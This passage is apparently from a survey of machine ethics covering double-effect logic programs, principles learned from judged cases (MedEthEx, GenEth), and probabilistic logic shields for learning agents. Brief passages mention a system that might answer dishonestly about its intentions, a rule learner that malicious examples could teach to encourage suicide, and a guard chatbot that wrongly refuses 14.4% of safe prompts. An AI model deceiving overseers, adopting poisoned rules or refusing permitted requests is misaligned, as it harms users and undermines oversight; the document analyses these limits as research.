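Suppose the jury first hears that the bridge was dry and that Ian was not running. The program returns a guilty verdict. If a new witness then establishes that the bridge was slippery, the probability falls from 0.97 to 0.45 and the verdict becomes "not guilty". The jury can easily follow the explanation because it shows which evidence changed the verdict and how far the probability fell.

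A more basic fault is that the program allows for only two possibilities, that Ian shoved the man intentionally or by accident. It leaves out the possibility that the man jumped or slipped. The 0.97 is therefore the probability that Ian acted intentionally if he shoved the man, and a court would also need evidence that he shoved him. Han and colleagues say that they did not intend the example to capture the full complexity of a court case.

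### What counts as the harm

With QUALM's test, the programmer does not have to label a killing as intended, but still has to choose which statement describes the harm. In the foggy program, the harm is `hit`. Suppose the programmer adds the rule `dies :- hit` and treats `dies` as the harm instead. On the looping track, switching off the man's death does not stop the trolley from hitting him, and his body still saves the five. The test therefore treats his death as a side effect and permits the action. After the same change, the test would also permit Ian to shove the man off the bridge. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia lists among the main criticisms of double effect.

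*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a related failure in a smart home that applied the doctrine of double effect to a fire at night. People could leave only if they could see, so the house had to turn on the lights. The developers had given the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. This made the lights a bad effect that served as a means to a good one, so the doctrine forbade the evacuation.

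The developers at first disagreed on a solution, but Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to the evacuation. This would work, but the same move excuses Ian when the programmer separates the man's death from the collision. It would be safer to apply the prohibition only to serious harms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition does.

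Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that approval by the people affected is not enough, since many of them would have read these few rules and missed the problem. They recommend also checking the program against specific requirements, for example that it chooses to evacuate in a fire whatever the time of day or other circumstances.

### What the trolley programs establish

A smart home with only four causal rules produced a dangerous error, and the trolley programs are about as small. Pereira and Saptawijaya never tested the same program on all their cases, let alone on a realistic situation with hundreds of possible consequences. They had to rewrite the preference for a variant in which either the man or the rock, but not both, is next to Ian. When only the man is there, the usual preference would discard the decision to watch because shoving the rock would save more lives, even though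 there is no rock.

Some researchers automate double effect with general rules instead of writing it case by case. According to *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), Berreby and colleagues' rules forbid an action if it is bad in itself, if one of its bad effects leads to a good one, or if its overall effects are bad. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) use a related principle that allows harm as a side effect but not as a means to the agent's goals. General rules make it harder to adjust the doctrine to get the expected answer, but someone must still supply the causes and values for each case.

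Another objection is that success is measured by majority opinion. Pereira and Saptawijaya call a decision "appropriate" if it agrees with most people's judgement, but a majority can be wrong, and its judgement can differ from one survey to another. In the results they used for ACORDA, most people rejected the diversion in the Loop case, and so did ACORDA. Their later paper cites a study in which 56% accepted it, and offers triple effect as the justification. A programmer who can choose between two doctrines can match either result, so agreement with a survey is very weak evidence that a program reasons well about ethics.

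Pereira and Saptawijaya reply that they want to show that logic programming can express different moral views and derive the verdicts philosophers associate with them, not to defend these doctrines or resolve the dilemmas. This is a fair answer to the complaint about majorities. It is more convincing for QUALM, where the same test gives different verdicts on different causal rules, than for ACORDA, where the programmer could have produced any verdict by changing a label.

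### Intentions as part of the logic

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) argues that logic programming is not expressive enough for the doctrine because it cannot soundly represent what an agent believes or intends. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe owns it. A program that treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and wrongly conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer.

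Their own logic has special operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. An action complies with double effect if it meets four conditions:

- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They add a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation, but leave automating it to future work. Their prover permitted throwing a switch to save two people, though one person would die, and forbade pushing someone in front of the trolley. Each scenario took fewer than 40 formulas, so the test is no larger than Pereira and Saptawijaya's.

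The two approaches differ more in how they identify a means. QUALM removes the harmful event, whereas Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove everything involved in it. To test whether the man's death is a means, they delete every formula that mentions the man. Without him nothing stops the trolley, so it makes no difference whether the programmer calls the harm a collision or a death. This largely avoids the problem of closeness but creates another difficulty when the same person is both harmed and helped. If an operation cures a patient but causes pain, deleting the patient also deletes the cure, so the pain counts as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is "far from perfect" and becomes less intuitive when two effects involve the same object.

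The condition on intentions can distinguish agents that QUALM's test would treat alike. For example, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other complies with double effect. The dog's death is not what saves the person in either case, so a test based on causes alone would pass both.

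Applying the condition requires knowing what the system intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that verifying a complete black box is impossible. Asking the system would not solve this, because the answer might be dishonest. The requirement is easy to meet for a planner with an explicit goal but not for a neural network.

*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019), a later work on the same approach, points out that the doctrine of double effect cannot account for self-sacrifice, and uses an extended version that can.

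### Ranked rules in learning agents and language models

Recent work still puts prohibitions ahead of the greater good, but in systems that do not use abduction. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 trolley-style environments for agents that learn by trial and error, and scores each agent against a ranked list of norms. In one environment, doing nothing kills five people, throwing a switch kills three and pushing a bystander kills one. If avoiding personal harm ranks above minimising deaths, the two norms are weighted 200 to 1, and the scores are 0.995 for doing nothing, 0.997 for the switch and 0.004 for the push. The switch scores highest, and ACORDA's two stages would choose it too.

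Unlike an integrity constraint, the weights allow trade-offs. An agent could accept a chance of up to 0.5% of pushing someone if this improved its score on deaths enough. This is arguably more sensible for a robot that can never be certain what its actions will cause, since a strict constraint against any risk of harm might rule out every action. Rosen and colleagues report "key limitations" in the standard safe-learning methods they tried on these tasks.

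Language models can receive the same ranking in words. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark of moral reasoning, presents the Footbridge case with an instruction to put a ban on direct physical harm above minimising the number of people harmed. The benchmark counts a refusal to answer as choosing to do nothing, so the five die. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes double effect as an article in a written constitution for a "deontological agent", one that follows moral rules whatever the consequences. A model can apply such an article to situations for which nobody has written causal rules. But the model has to decide what counts as a means, and there is no derivation that a reader could use to check that decision.

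## Ethical rules learned from judged cases

Programmers wrote the moral rules of the trolley programs by hand. With inductive logic programming, ethicists can instead judge individual cases, and the system searches for a principle that matches their verdicts. This suits ethics because people are often surer that a particular act was wrong than of any general rule that would explain why.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) starts from the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which are obligations that a stronger duty can override. Ross listed seven, including keeping promises and avoiding harm, but offered only intuition for settling conflicts between them. Anderson and colleagues tried to learn a decision procedure for one such conflict in medicine.

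### Four patients who refuse treatment

MedEthEx advises a health worker whose patient, a competent adult, has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties matter: nonmaleficence (preventing harm), beneficence (improving the patient's quality of life) and respect for autonomy. Each action gets a score for each duty, from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (greatest satisfaction).

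The harm at stake can be absent, moderate or severe, and so can the loss of benefit. The refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. MedEthEx learned from four of them:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
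| A drug that would ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because the patient denies having cancer | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

The last column gives the right action's scores minus the wrong action's for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores (−2, −2, 2) and trying again scores (2, 2, −1), so the difference is (−4, −4, 3). Reversing the signs gives a negative example, which the learned principle must not cover.

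MedEthEx learned four clauses that amount to one principle. The health worker should try again if a patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal.

No fixed set of weights for the three duties could reproduce both the antibiotic and chemotherapy verdicts. If n, b and a are the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4n + 4b. The chemotherapy case requires 2n + 2b > 2a, or 4n + 4b > 4a. Together they imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible if respecting autonomy counts in an action's favour. This result depends on the scale. Suitable weights would exist if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 for autonomy instead of 2.

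Anderson and colleagues see the principle as support for Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. The four verdicts do not establish this. Under the principle, the worker should try again over a moderate harm but not over a moderate loss of benefit, yet every patient who faced a harm also lost a benefit. A different principle could rate harm and lost benefit from 0 to 2 each, and require the worker to challenge a refusal that was not fully autonomous if the two ratings added up to at least 2. This would fit all four verdicts while treating the two duties equally.

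The rival principles disagree on only one of the 18 cases, in which moderate harm is the only thing at stake. Ethicists may well prefer MedEthEx's answer, but that answer came from the learning algorithm, which constrains as few duties as it can. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of clauses would also fit.

### How GenEth learns when a car should take over

With *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the method to other dilemmas, such as whether a car should take control when its driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. GenEth starts with no list of relevant features. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and scores the two possible actions on them.

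The first two cases involve preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, in that order:

- In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control, so the difference is (0, 0, 2).
- In case 2, the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to take control, so the difference is (0, 2, −2).

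A principle consists of clauses that set a lower bound for each difference, and one action is preferable to another if it meets all the bounds in at least one clause. After case 1, GenEth begins with the bounds (−2, −2, −2), which every possible set of differences meets, including the negative example (0, 0, −2). It then raises the bounds until they exclude the negative example. Raising the bound for autonomy to −1 is enough, so the first principle is "autonomy at least −1".

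Case 2 breaks this principle, because the right action there has an autonomy difference of −2. GenEth starts again from the most general bounds. To exclude both negative examples, it raises the bounds for lane-keeping and autonomy to −1, but this also excludes the right answer to case 2. It therefore adds a second clause, "lane-keeping at least 1". The new principle classifies all four examples correctly:

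| Example | Difference | Lane-keeping ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 | Lane-keeping ≥ 1 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, positive | (0, 0, 2) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Case 1, negative | (0, 0, −2) | No | No | No |
| Case 2, positive | (0, 2, −2) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Case 2, negative | (0, −2, 2) | No | No | No |

At this stage the principle ignores collisions entirely. Four more cases bring in speeding and imminent harm to people, and lead to a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

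- Lane-keeping is at least 1.
- Collision prevention is at least 1.
- Harm prevention is at least 1.
- Speed-limit compliance is at least 1 and harm prevention is at least −1.
- Lane-keeping, autonomy, speed-limit compliance and harm prevention are all at least −1.

This still leaves a dangerous gap. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would keep the car in its lane and hit the pedestrian. Taking control is preferable under the first clause, and leaving the driver in control is preferable under the third, so the principle treats them as a tie. Anderson and Anderson say that six cases cannot cover everything and that more would refine the principle. If someone thought of this case and added it, GenEth would have to limit the harm that the first clause allows.

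The scores are also open to dispute. In case 4, the driver starts to brake for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, and leaving the driver in control scores −2 for preventing harm. In case 6, the driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake, but leaving the driver in control scores only −1. Few people would consider the first danger worse. The mistake, if it is one, doesn't affect the verdict in either case, but it could matter once further cases lead to finer thresholds.

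### Tracing a decision back to its cases

GenEth records which cases each clause covers, so an explanation can cite the clause that supports a decision and the judgements that the clause was learned from. For example, suppose a driver is slightly over the speed limit, and the scores for keeping to the limit are 1 if the car takes control and −1 if it leaves the driver in control. Taking control satisfies only the fourth clause, with a difference of 2 for speed. That clause comes from case 5, in which the ethicist judged that the car should take over from a driver who was greatly exceeding the limit for no apparent reason.

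The driver can now contest the clause's threshold for speed, since the clause requires a difference of only 1, while the difference in case 5 was 4. None of the six cases GenEth learned from involves slight speeding, and the driver could reasonably argue that slight speeding does not justify taking over. A derivation from a hand-written rule would show that the rule applied, but not which judgements the rule was based on.

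### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with the system's. They call this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. The questions covered four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers (about 88%). No question had a majority against the system, and all five agreed with it on 17 of the 28.

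Two features of the design make the result look better than it is. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the system every time. Without that ethicist, agreement was 95 out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions, including six of the eight on driving, were cases that GenEth had learned from. Since GenEth's principles always fit their training cases, those questions test only whether other ethicists share the original verdicts. They don't test whether the principles extend to new cases, as they would need to for a car on the road.

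Anderson and Anderson believe they could raise the score by rewording the questions to make the relevant features clearer. This might remove misunderstandings, but it would also steer the ethicists towards the features the project had already chosen.

### Filling the gaps in a code of conduct

A company's code of conduct may require honesty and empathy without specifying what they involve in a particular conversation. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) propose a customer-service chatbot that combines known rules with learned ones. They write the known rules in answer set programming. One such rule is that giving a customer incorrect information is unethical. For the missing rules, a trainer enters sample requests and replies, then labels the replies. ILED, an incremental ILP system, revises its rules as the examples arrive.

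In an illustrative example, the first reply promotes a product as a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence, and the trainer labels it unethical. ILED's first rule is that every reply is unethical. The second reply has supporting evidence and the trainer accepts it, so ILED narrows the rule to replies that lack evidence. The third reply tells customers they will get fat without the product. It exploits emotions and spreads a false belief, and the trainer labels it unethical. The fourth exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. ILED now has a second rule, that spreading a false belief is unethical.

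Dyoub and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate customers by evoking fear or sadness. But because the trainer accepted the fourth reply, any rules that fit the labels must allow some replies that exploit emotions. Someone reading the two rules could spot this gap, which is a good reason to have ethicists approve learned rules by consensus, as Dyoub and colleagues suggested a year later. The 2019 experiment used only a small set of examples, and the paper leaves testing in real conversations to future work. *Towards practical ethics for AI* (Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a modular framework for deriving ethical rules from experience and illustrates it with two medical case studies.

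### When the judgements conflict

All these systems need cases labelled with definite verdicts to learn from. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, a paper on a medical ethics project, points out that such labels are much harder to obtain in ethics than in, say, tumour detection, because what is right can be highly controversial.

GenEth treats a contradiction as a sign that the cases are incompletely described. Suppose two drivers are speeding equally, one to get a passenger to hospital and the other for no reason, and the ethicist would stop only the second driver. If the two cases have identical scores, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature, such as preventing harm, or use a finer scale.

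Wang, Li and Bao (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, modify ILED, which fails when examples contradict one another. Their version scores each candidate rule by subtracting the number of examples that conflict with it from the number that support it, and keeps the rule with the higher score. In their one ethical test, a teenager tells a chatbot, "I am so sad, I want to die", and people disagree about whether the chatbot should encourage or restrain the teenager. The system keeps the rule to restrain. Wang and colleagues call this rule ethical because it agrees with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not let a human come to harm.

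But the system kept the right rule because more examples supported it, not because it applied Asimov's law. If malicious users had supplied most of the examples, it would have learned to encourage suicide. It could also discard the drive to hospital as an error, since most speeding drivers have no such excuse. The method also has limits in handling errors. In a test on recognising activities in video, its F1 score on new data (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.93 when 0.1% of the labels were inconsistent to 0.66 when 1% were. It still did much better than two simpler ways of adapting ILED.

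Courts are another source of verdicts. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) encoded articles of the Italian Criminal Code by hand and used ILASP to learn further rules from past judgments. They used about 22 judgments for most groups of articles and 70 for the largest. Past judgments are not binding in Italy, so the program marks any conclusion that relies on a learned rule. It also leaves some conflicts for a person to resolve. For example, Italy's highest criminal court treated neck pain as an illness in 2008, but a lower court treated it as mere pain in 2022. One legal principle favours the higher court and another favours the later ruling, so the program reports a contradiction.

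The learning in XAI-LAW was often limited. For assault and personal injury, ILASP took a quarter of a second to choose among 21 candidate rules that people had written. When it generated the candidates itself, it produced 93,996 and learning took more than nine minutes. For some other groups of articles, generating candidates would have exceeded the available memory. Dovier and colleagues report these times, but not how well the learned rules predict new verdicts.

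Two other recent proposals do not use ILP. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) encodes conflicting moral judgements from online comments as constraints that a solver may violate for a penalty. Each commenter's influence depends on ratings for qualities such as fairness and lack of bias, so the result depends on who defines those qualities. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a human "moral judge" corrects an agent case by case, stating the obligation it violated and the reason for that obligation. The agent applies the correction whenever the same morally relevant facts recur. Stating the reason could reduce the ambiguity found in MedEthEx, where several principles fitted the same verdicts.

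Anderson and Anderson argue that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect consensus in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous systems, because we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They also argue that GenEth can reveal whether ethicists who disagree are disputing which features matter, how strongly those features are present or how much weight they deserve.

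This is a good answer for an adviser like MedEthEx, which can leave a disputed case to the health worker. It will need to do so, because MedEthEx was built for dilemmas about refused treatment, the most contested domain in the Ethical Turing Test. The answer works less well for the car, which cannot abstain because leaving the driver in control is one of the two disputed options. A system would also have to recognise disputed cases, and a learned principle does not identify them. MedEthEx's principle gives a verdict on all 18 cases without distinguishing the four it was learned from.

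## Probabilistic safety rules inside learning agents

MedEthEx and GenEth start from cases a person has already described and scored, whereas a self-driving car has to work out from a camera image whether anything is in its way, and it can be wrong. If the car learns by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, it also needs safety rules before it has learned to drive. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems. A neural network produces a policy, which gives each available action a probability. A ProbLog program then computes how likely each action is to be safe and shifts the policy towards the safer ones. The agent picks an action at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

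### From a rule to a changed action

This program is adapted from their example of a car:

```
0.2::act(brake) ; 0.3::act(steer) ; 0.5::act(accelerate).
1.0::obstacle(front).
1.0::obstacle(side).
0.1::crash :- act(brake).
0.4::crash :- act(steer), obstacle(side).
0.9::crash :- act(accelerate), obstacle(front).
safe :- not crash.
```

The first line is the policy. The next two are sensor readings from a second neural network, which assigns both obstacles a probability of 1 here. A person writes the other lines. The probability of `safe` is 0.9 if the car brakes, 0.6 if it steers and 0.1 if it accelerates. The safety of the policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability that the agent chooses each action: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.41.

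If π(a | s) is the policy's probability of action a in situation s, the shielded policy π⁺ is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s),

where P_π(safe | s) is the policy's safety.

| Action | Policy | Safety | Policy × safety | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Steer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

This is ordinary conditioning, as in the question of which fault ruptured given that Stromboli erupted. The last column gives the probability of each action given that there is no crash. The policy's safety rises from 0.41 to 0.67, and Yang and colleagues prove that shielding never lowers safety as measured by the program. But steering becomes more likely despite its 40% chance of causing a crash, because shielding raises the probability of any action that is safer than the policy's average.

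The correction is milder when sensor readings are less certain. In the example in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), an article in which Yang explains the method, the car has five possible actions and the estimated probability of an obstacle ahead is 0.8. Accelerating then has a safety of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, and the probability of choosing it falls from 0.5 to 0.24.

### Blocking actions outright

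A traditional shield rejects unsafe actions, so it has to class every action as safe or unsafe. With a cut-off at 0.5, it would forbid accelerating in the example and leave braking with a probability of 0.4 and steering with 0.6. The policy's safety would be 0.72, better than the 0.67 from reweighting. However, this shield treats steering as no worse than braking, and would forbid steering if its safety fell from 0.51 to 0.49.

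Blocking also causes a problem in training. Reinforcement learning often uses policy gradients, which adjust the network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. With a blocking shield, the agent acts on the filtered policy, but the usual method updates the unfiltered one as if nothing had been blocked. The agent can end up with a poor policy even if the shield always identifies safe actions correctly.

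The reweighting formula avoids this because it is differentiable, which means that training can calculate how a small change in the network's output would change the shielded policy. It can therefore update the policy that the agent really uses. This is not enough on its own, since the agent still accelerates sometimes. If accelerating earns high rewards, training will make the network favour it more and undo part of the shield's correction. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty, the safety loss

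L = −log P_π⁺(safe | s),

multiplied by a weight α. The loss is zero for a completely safe policy. In the example, moving 0.1 of the original policy from accelerating to braking would raise the shielded policy's safety from 0.67 to 0.72, so the penalty pushes the network in that direction. The car can learn this without hitting anything, because the program rates every action, including those the car has never tried.

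### Explaining the change

The program can explain that the car became less likely to accelerate because the sensor reported an obstacle in front, and a rule gives accelerating towards an obstacle a 90% chance of a crash. It can also answer a contrastive question. With no obstacle in front, the shielded probability of accelerating would have been 0.58 instead of 0.12.

This explanation is faithful, but it covers only the change to the policy. It does not show why the first network gave accelerating a high probability or why the second one detected an obstacle. It also does not fully explain any single action, because the agent picks each action at random from the policy and may still accelerate. Yang and colleagues measured rewards and rule violations but did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

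### Three games

Their experiments used two versions each of three games. In Stars, the agent collects stars and must avoid stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, the car must stay off the grass. The table averages the two versions of each game, using sensors that were more than 99% accurate in validation. The first number is the reward at the end of training, and the second is the number of violations during training, both scaled to run from 0 to 1:

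| Game | No shield | Blocking shield | Blocking shield with random exceptions | Probabilistic logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.59 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.30 | 0.55 / 0.28 | 0.60 / 0.18 |
| Pacman | 0.65 / 0.87 | 0.59 / 0.70 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| Car Racing | 0.68 / 0.58 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.18 |

Reweighting helps most when the rules are incomplete. The probabilistic shield did best in Car Racing, where the sensors detect grass but not the car's momentum. An agent that relies on them completely turns too late, and the blocking shield led to more violations than no shield at all. In Pacman, the probabilistic shield was barely safer than a blocking shield that let through random exceptions. In the easier version of Stars, the rules described the danger completely, and the blocking shield had a violation score of 0.00, compared with 0.01 for the probabilistic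 one.

The comparison may make the probabilistic shield look slightly better than it is, because Yang and colleagues chose the α with the fewest violations for each version and reported results from the same runs. A higher α is not always safer. In the harder racing game, raising it from 0.5 to 5 cut the reward from 0.74 to 0.21 and increased violations from 0.17 to 0.77.

### Several agents

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent its own shield (SMARL). Here "safe" can mean following any norm, such as cooperating. In their stag hunt, two hunters earn 5 each if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who tries it alone is penalized. Hunting a hare earns 2 whatever the other hunter does. Unshielded agents settled on hares and averaged 1.99, while agents whose shield classified hunting hares as unsafe averaged 5.00.

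That result was guaranteed, because the shield left only one possible action. A version on a grid is more informative. The weak shield applied only near the stag, while the strong one told agents to approach the stag, wait for each other and then hunt it:

| Shield | Stags caught per episode | Failed solo hunts (penalties) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 5.5 | 16 |
| Weak | 12.8 | 14.3 | 80 |
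| Strong | 77.3 | 11.1 | 393 |

The strong shield did far better, but its programmers had already written most of the strategy. With both shields, following the norm also led to more failed solo hunts.

Norms can also spread between agents that share network parameters. In a game where five players could pay into a common pot, unshielded agents became more cooperative if they shared parameters with shielded ones, even when the pot was halved before being divided, so that cooperating made the group poorer. Mistaken norms can therefore spread too. The theoretical guarantee is only that each agent's policy is at least as safe as before by the standard of its own shield. Two cars could still swerve into the same gap if the move was safe under each car's rules.

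### Looking further ahead

Most of these rules cover only the next step. A car can safely accelerate towards a green light and then be unable to stop when the light turns red. In Pacman, Yang and colleagues reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57 by extending the program from one step to three. But a fourth step raised the number of sensors to 40 and the evaluation time to 27 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single step.

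Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, instead shield options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction. The safety of an option o is the expected product of the safety of its steps:

P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s₀, a₀) · P(safe | s₁, a₁) · … ]

If an option always takes three steps with a safety of 0.9 each, its safety is 0.73. The agent then reweights options with the same formula as before. Computing the expectation exactly would require a full model of the environment, so a second network, called a critic, learns to estimate it from experience. After each step, the critic moves its estimate for the option towards the safety of that step multiplied by its estimate for the rest. If the step has a safety of 0.9 and the estimate for the rest is 0.5, the estimate for the whole option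 moves towards 0.45.

Ascari and colleagues tested this in LogiCity, a simulated city, on two maps where pedestrians block the shortest route during school time. They compared it with five other methods, including the one-step shield of 2023, penalties in the reward, and a constrained method that adjusts the penalty automatically. On the larger map, the car committed few violations with the one-step shield but never learned to reach the goal. With the option shield, it learned to reach the goal and committed 83% fewer violations than with the constrained method. On the smaller map, the car sometimes repeated its previous move instead of making the selected one. It reached the goal with both shields, and committed 75% fewer violations with the option shield than with the one-step shield.

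These figures are for a critic that learned alongside the policy. With a critic trained beforehand, the reduction on the smaller map was 98%, but that critic needed a separate data-collection phase. The percentages also don't show how many violations remained. In tuning runs on the larger map, the constrained method committed about 770 violations, so an 83% reduction would leave about 130.

The tests assumed correct rules, perfect sensors and ready-made options. The critic's score also leaves out whatever happens after an option ends, so an option can score well and still leave the car somewhere with no safe way out.

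### What the sensors miss

If the sensor in the first example wrongly gave the obstacle in front a probability of 0.01, accelerating would have a safety of 0.99, the highest of the three actions. The shield would then raise the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.58, so a shield with a bad sensor can be worse than no shield.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by having the perception network output a set of possible situations that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every situation in the set. In a simulation of an aeroplane taxiing, unsafe states were less likely with this shield than with one that used a single estimate. Because the rule is so strict, the shield may permit no action, in which case a person may have to take over.

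Language models can also serve as sensors. *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate whether facts such as "the request is harmful" hold for a conversation. ProbLog rules then determine whether a chatbot should keep its draft answer, refuse, or be more helpful. On 200 unsafe prompts, this reduced harmful answers from 22% to 0.5%, compared with 6% when a language model judged the draft directly. However, the chatbot wrongly refused or limited its help on 14.4% of 250 safe prompts, compared with 5.2% with the direct judge.

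The program missed one request for another person's official record. The model had assigned the request only a 0.06 probability of being harmful, and the program had no predicate for whether the user was authorised to see the record. The trace made this gap easy to find, but only because someone already knew the verdict was questionable.

The rules also multiply the probability that a request is harmful by the probability that the answer is harmful, which is correct only if the two are independent. If both are 0.7, the product is 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5, so the rules allow the answer. Since harmful answers mostly follow harmful requests, the true joint probability could be close to 0.7.

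### A prohibition or a trade-off

A probabilistic logic shield can express an absolute prohibition. If a rule makes shoving someone unsafe with certainty, the action's safety is zero, and so is its probability under the shielded policy, whatever the reward. This reproduces the integrity constraints of the trolley programs. But most prohibitions depend on facts the agent has to perceive. If the sensor's output gives a 70% probability that the object ahead is a person, driving at it has a safety of 0.3, and the agent may still do it.

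How likely that is depends on the network's original policy. In the first example, if that policy accelerated with probability 0.98 and gave 0.01 to each alternative, the shield would reduce the probability of accelerating only to 0.87. Training is meant to correct such a policy, but in the published version of their paper Yang and colleagues describe the goal as maximizing a weighted sum of safety and reward. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh a risk. Like the program about the two drugs, this one ignores how severe the harm would be. For anything the agent is unsure about, the rule works as a trade-off between risk and reward, even if its author meant it as a prohibition.

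Other researchers keep duties separate from rewards. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) states obligations, permissions and prohibitions in deontic logic, the logic of duties, and uses them to constrain an agent that maximizes reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes a "normative supervisor" that blocks any action that violates a duty. Blocking actions is closer to what people mean by a prohibition, but it can be short-sighted, because a permitted action may make a later violation unavoidable, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) points out. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent, which again balances the duty against another objective.

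A compromise between reweighting and blocking would be to reweight most actions but forbid any whose chance of killing someone exceeds a fixed limit. The limit would have to be very low, because small risks add up over many steps. Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound on the total risk for shields that apply such a limit at every step. With a limit of 1%, the bound over 100 steps is 63%. To keep the bound at 1%, the limit for each step would have to be about 0.01%.

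## Joining logical inference to neural networks

A shield needs sensors that already recognise obstacles, and training them normally takes images that people have labelled. Two methods avoid most of this labelling by training the network through the rules, so that only the final answers need labels. In abductive learning, a logic program corrects the network's labels and the network learns from the corrections. In DeepProbLog, the network supplies the probabilities of facts in a ProbLog program. Both produce derivations in readable terms such as "pedestrian" or "red light", but the truth of those derivations depends on whether the network applies the terms to the right things.

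### One sum, two methods

The usual test for both methods is adding handwritten digits. The network sees two images and has to learn to read them, but the training data contain only the sum. Suppose the recorded sum is 1, and a half-trained network gives these probabilities:

| Image | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 | Other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (really a 0) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second (really a 1) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

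Abductive learning treats the sum as the observation and the digit labels as abducibles:

1. The network's most likely labels are 0 and 0.
2. The program adds them and gets 0, which contradicts the recorded sum.
3. Abduction finds the pairs of digits that would give 1, which are (0,1) and (1,0).
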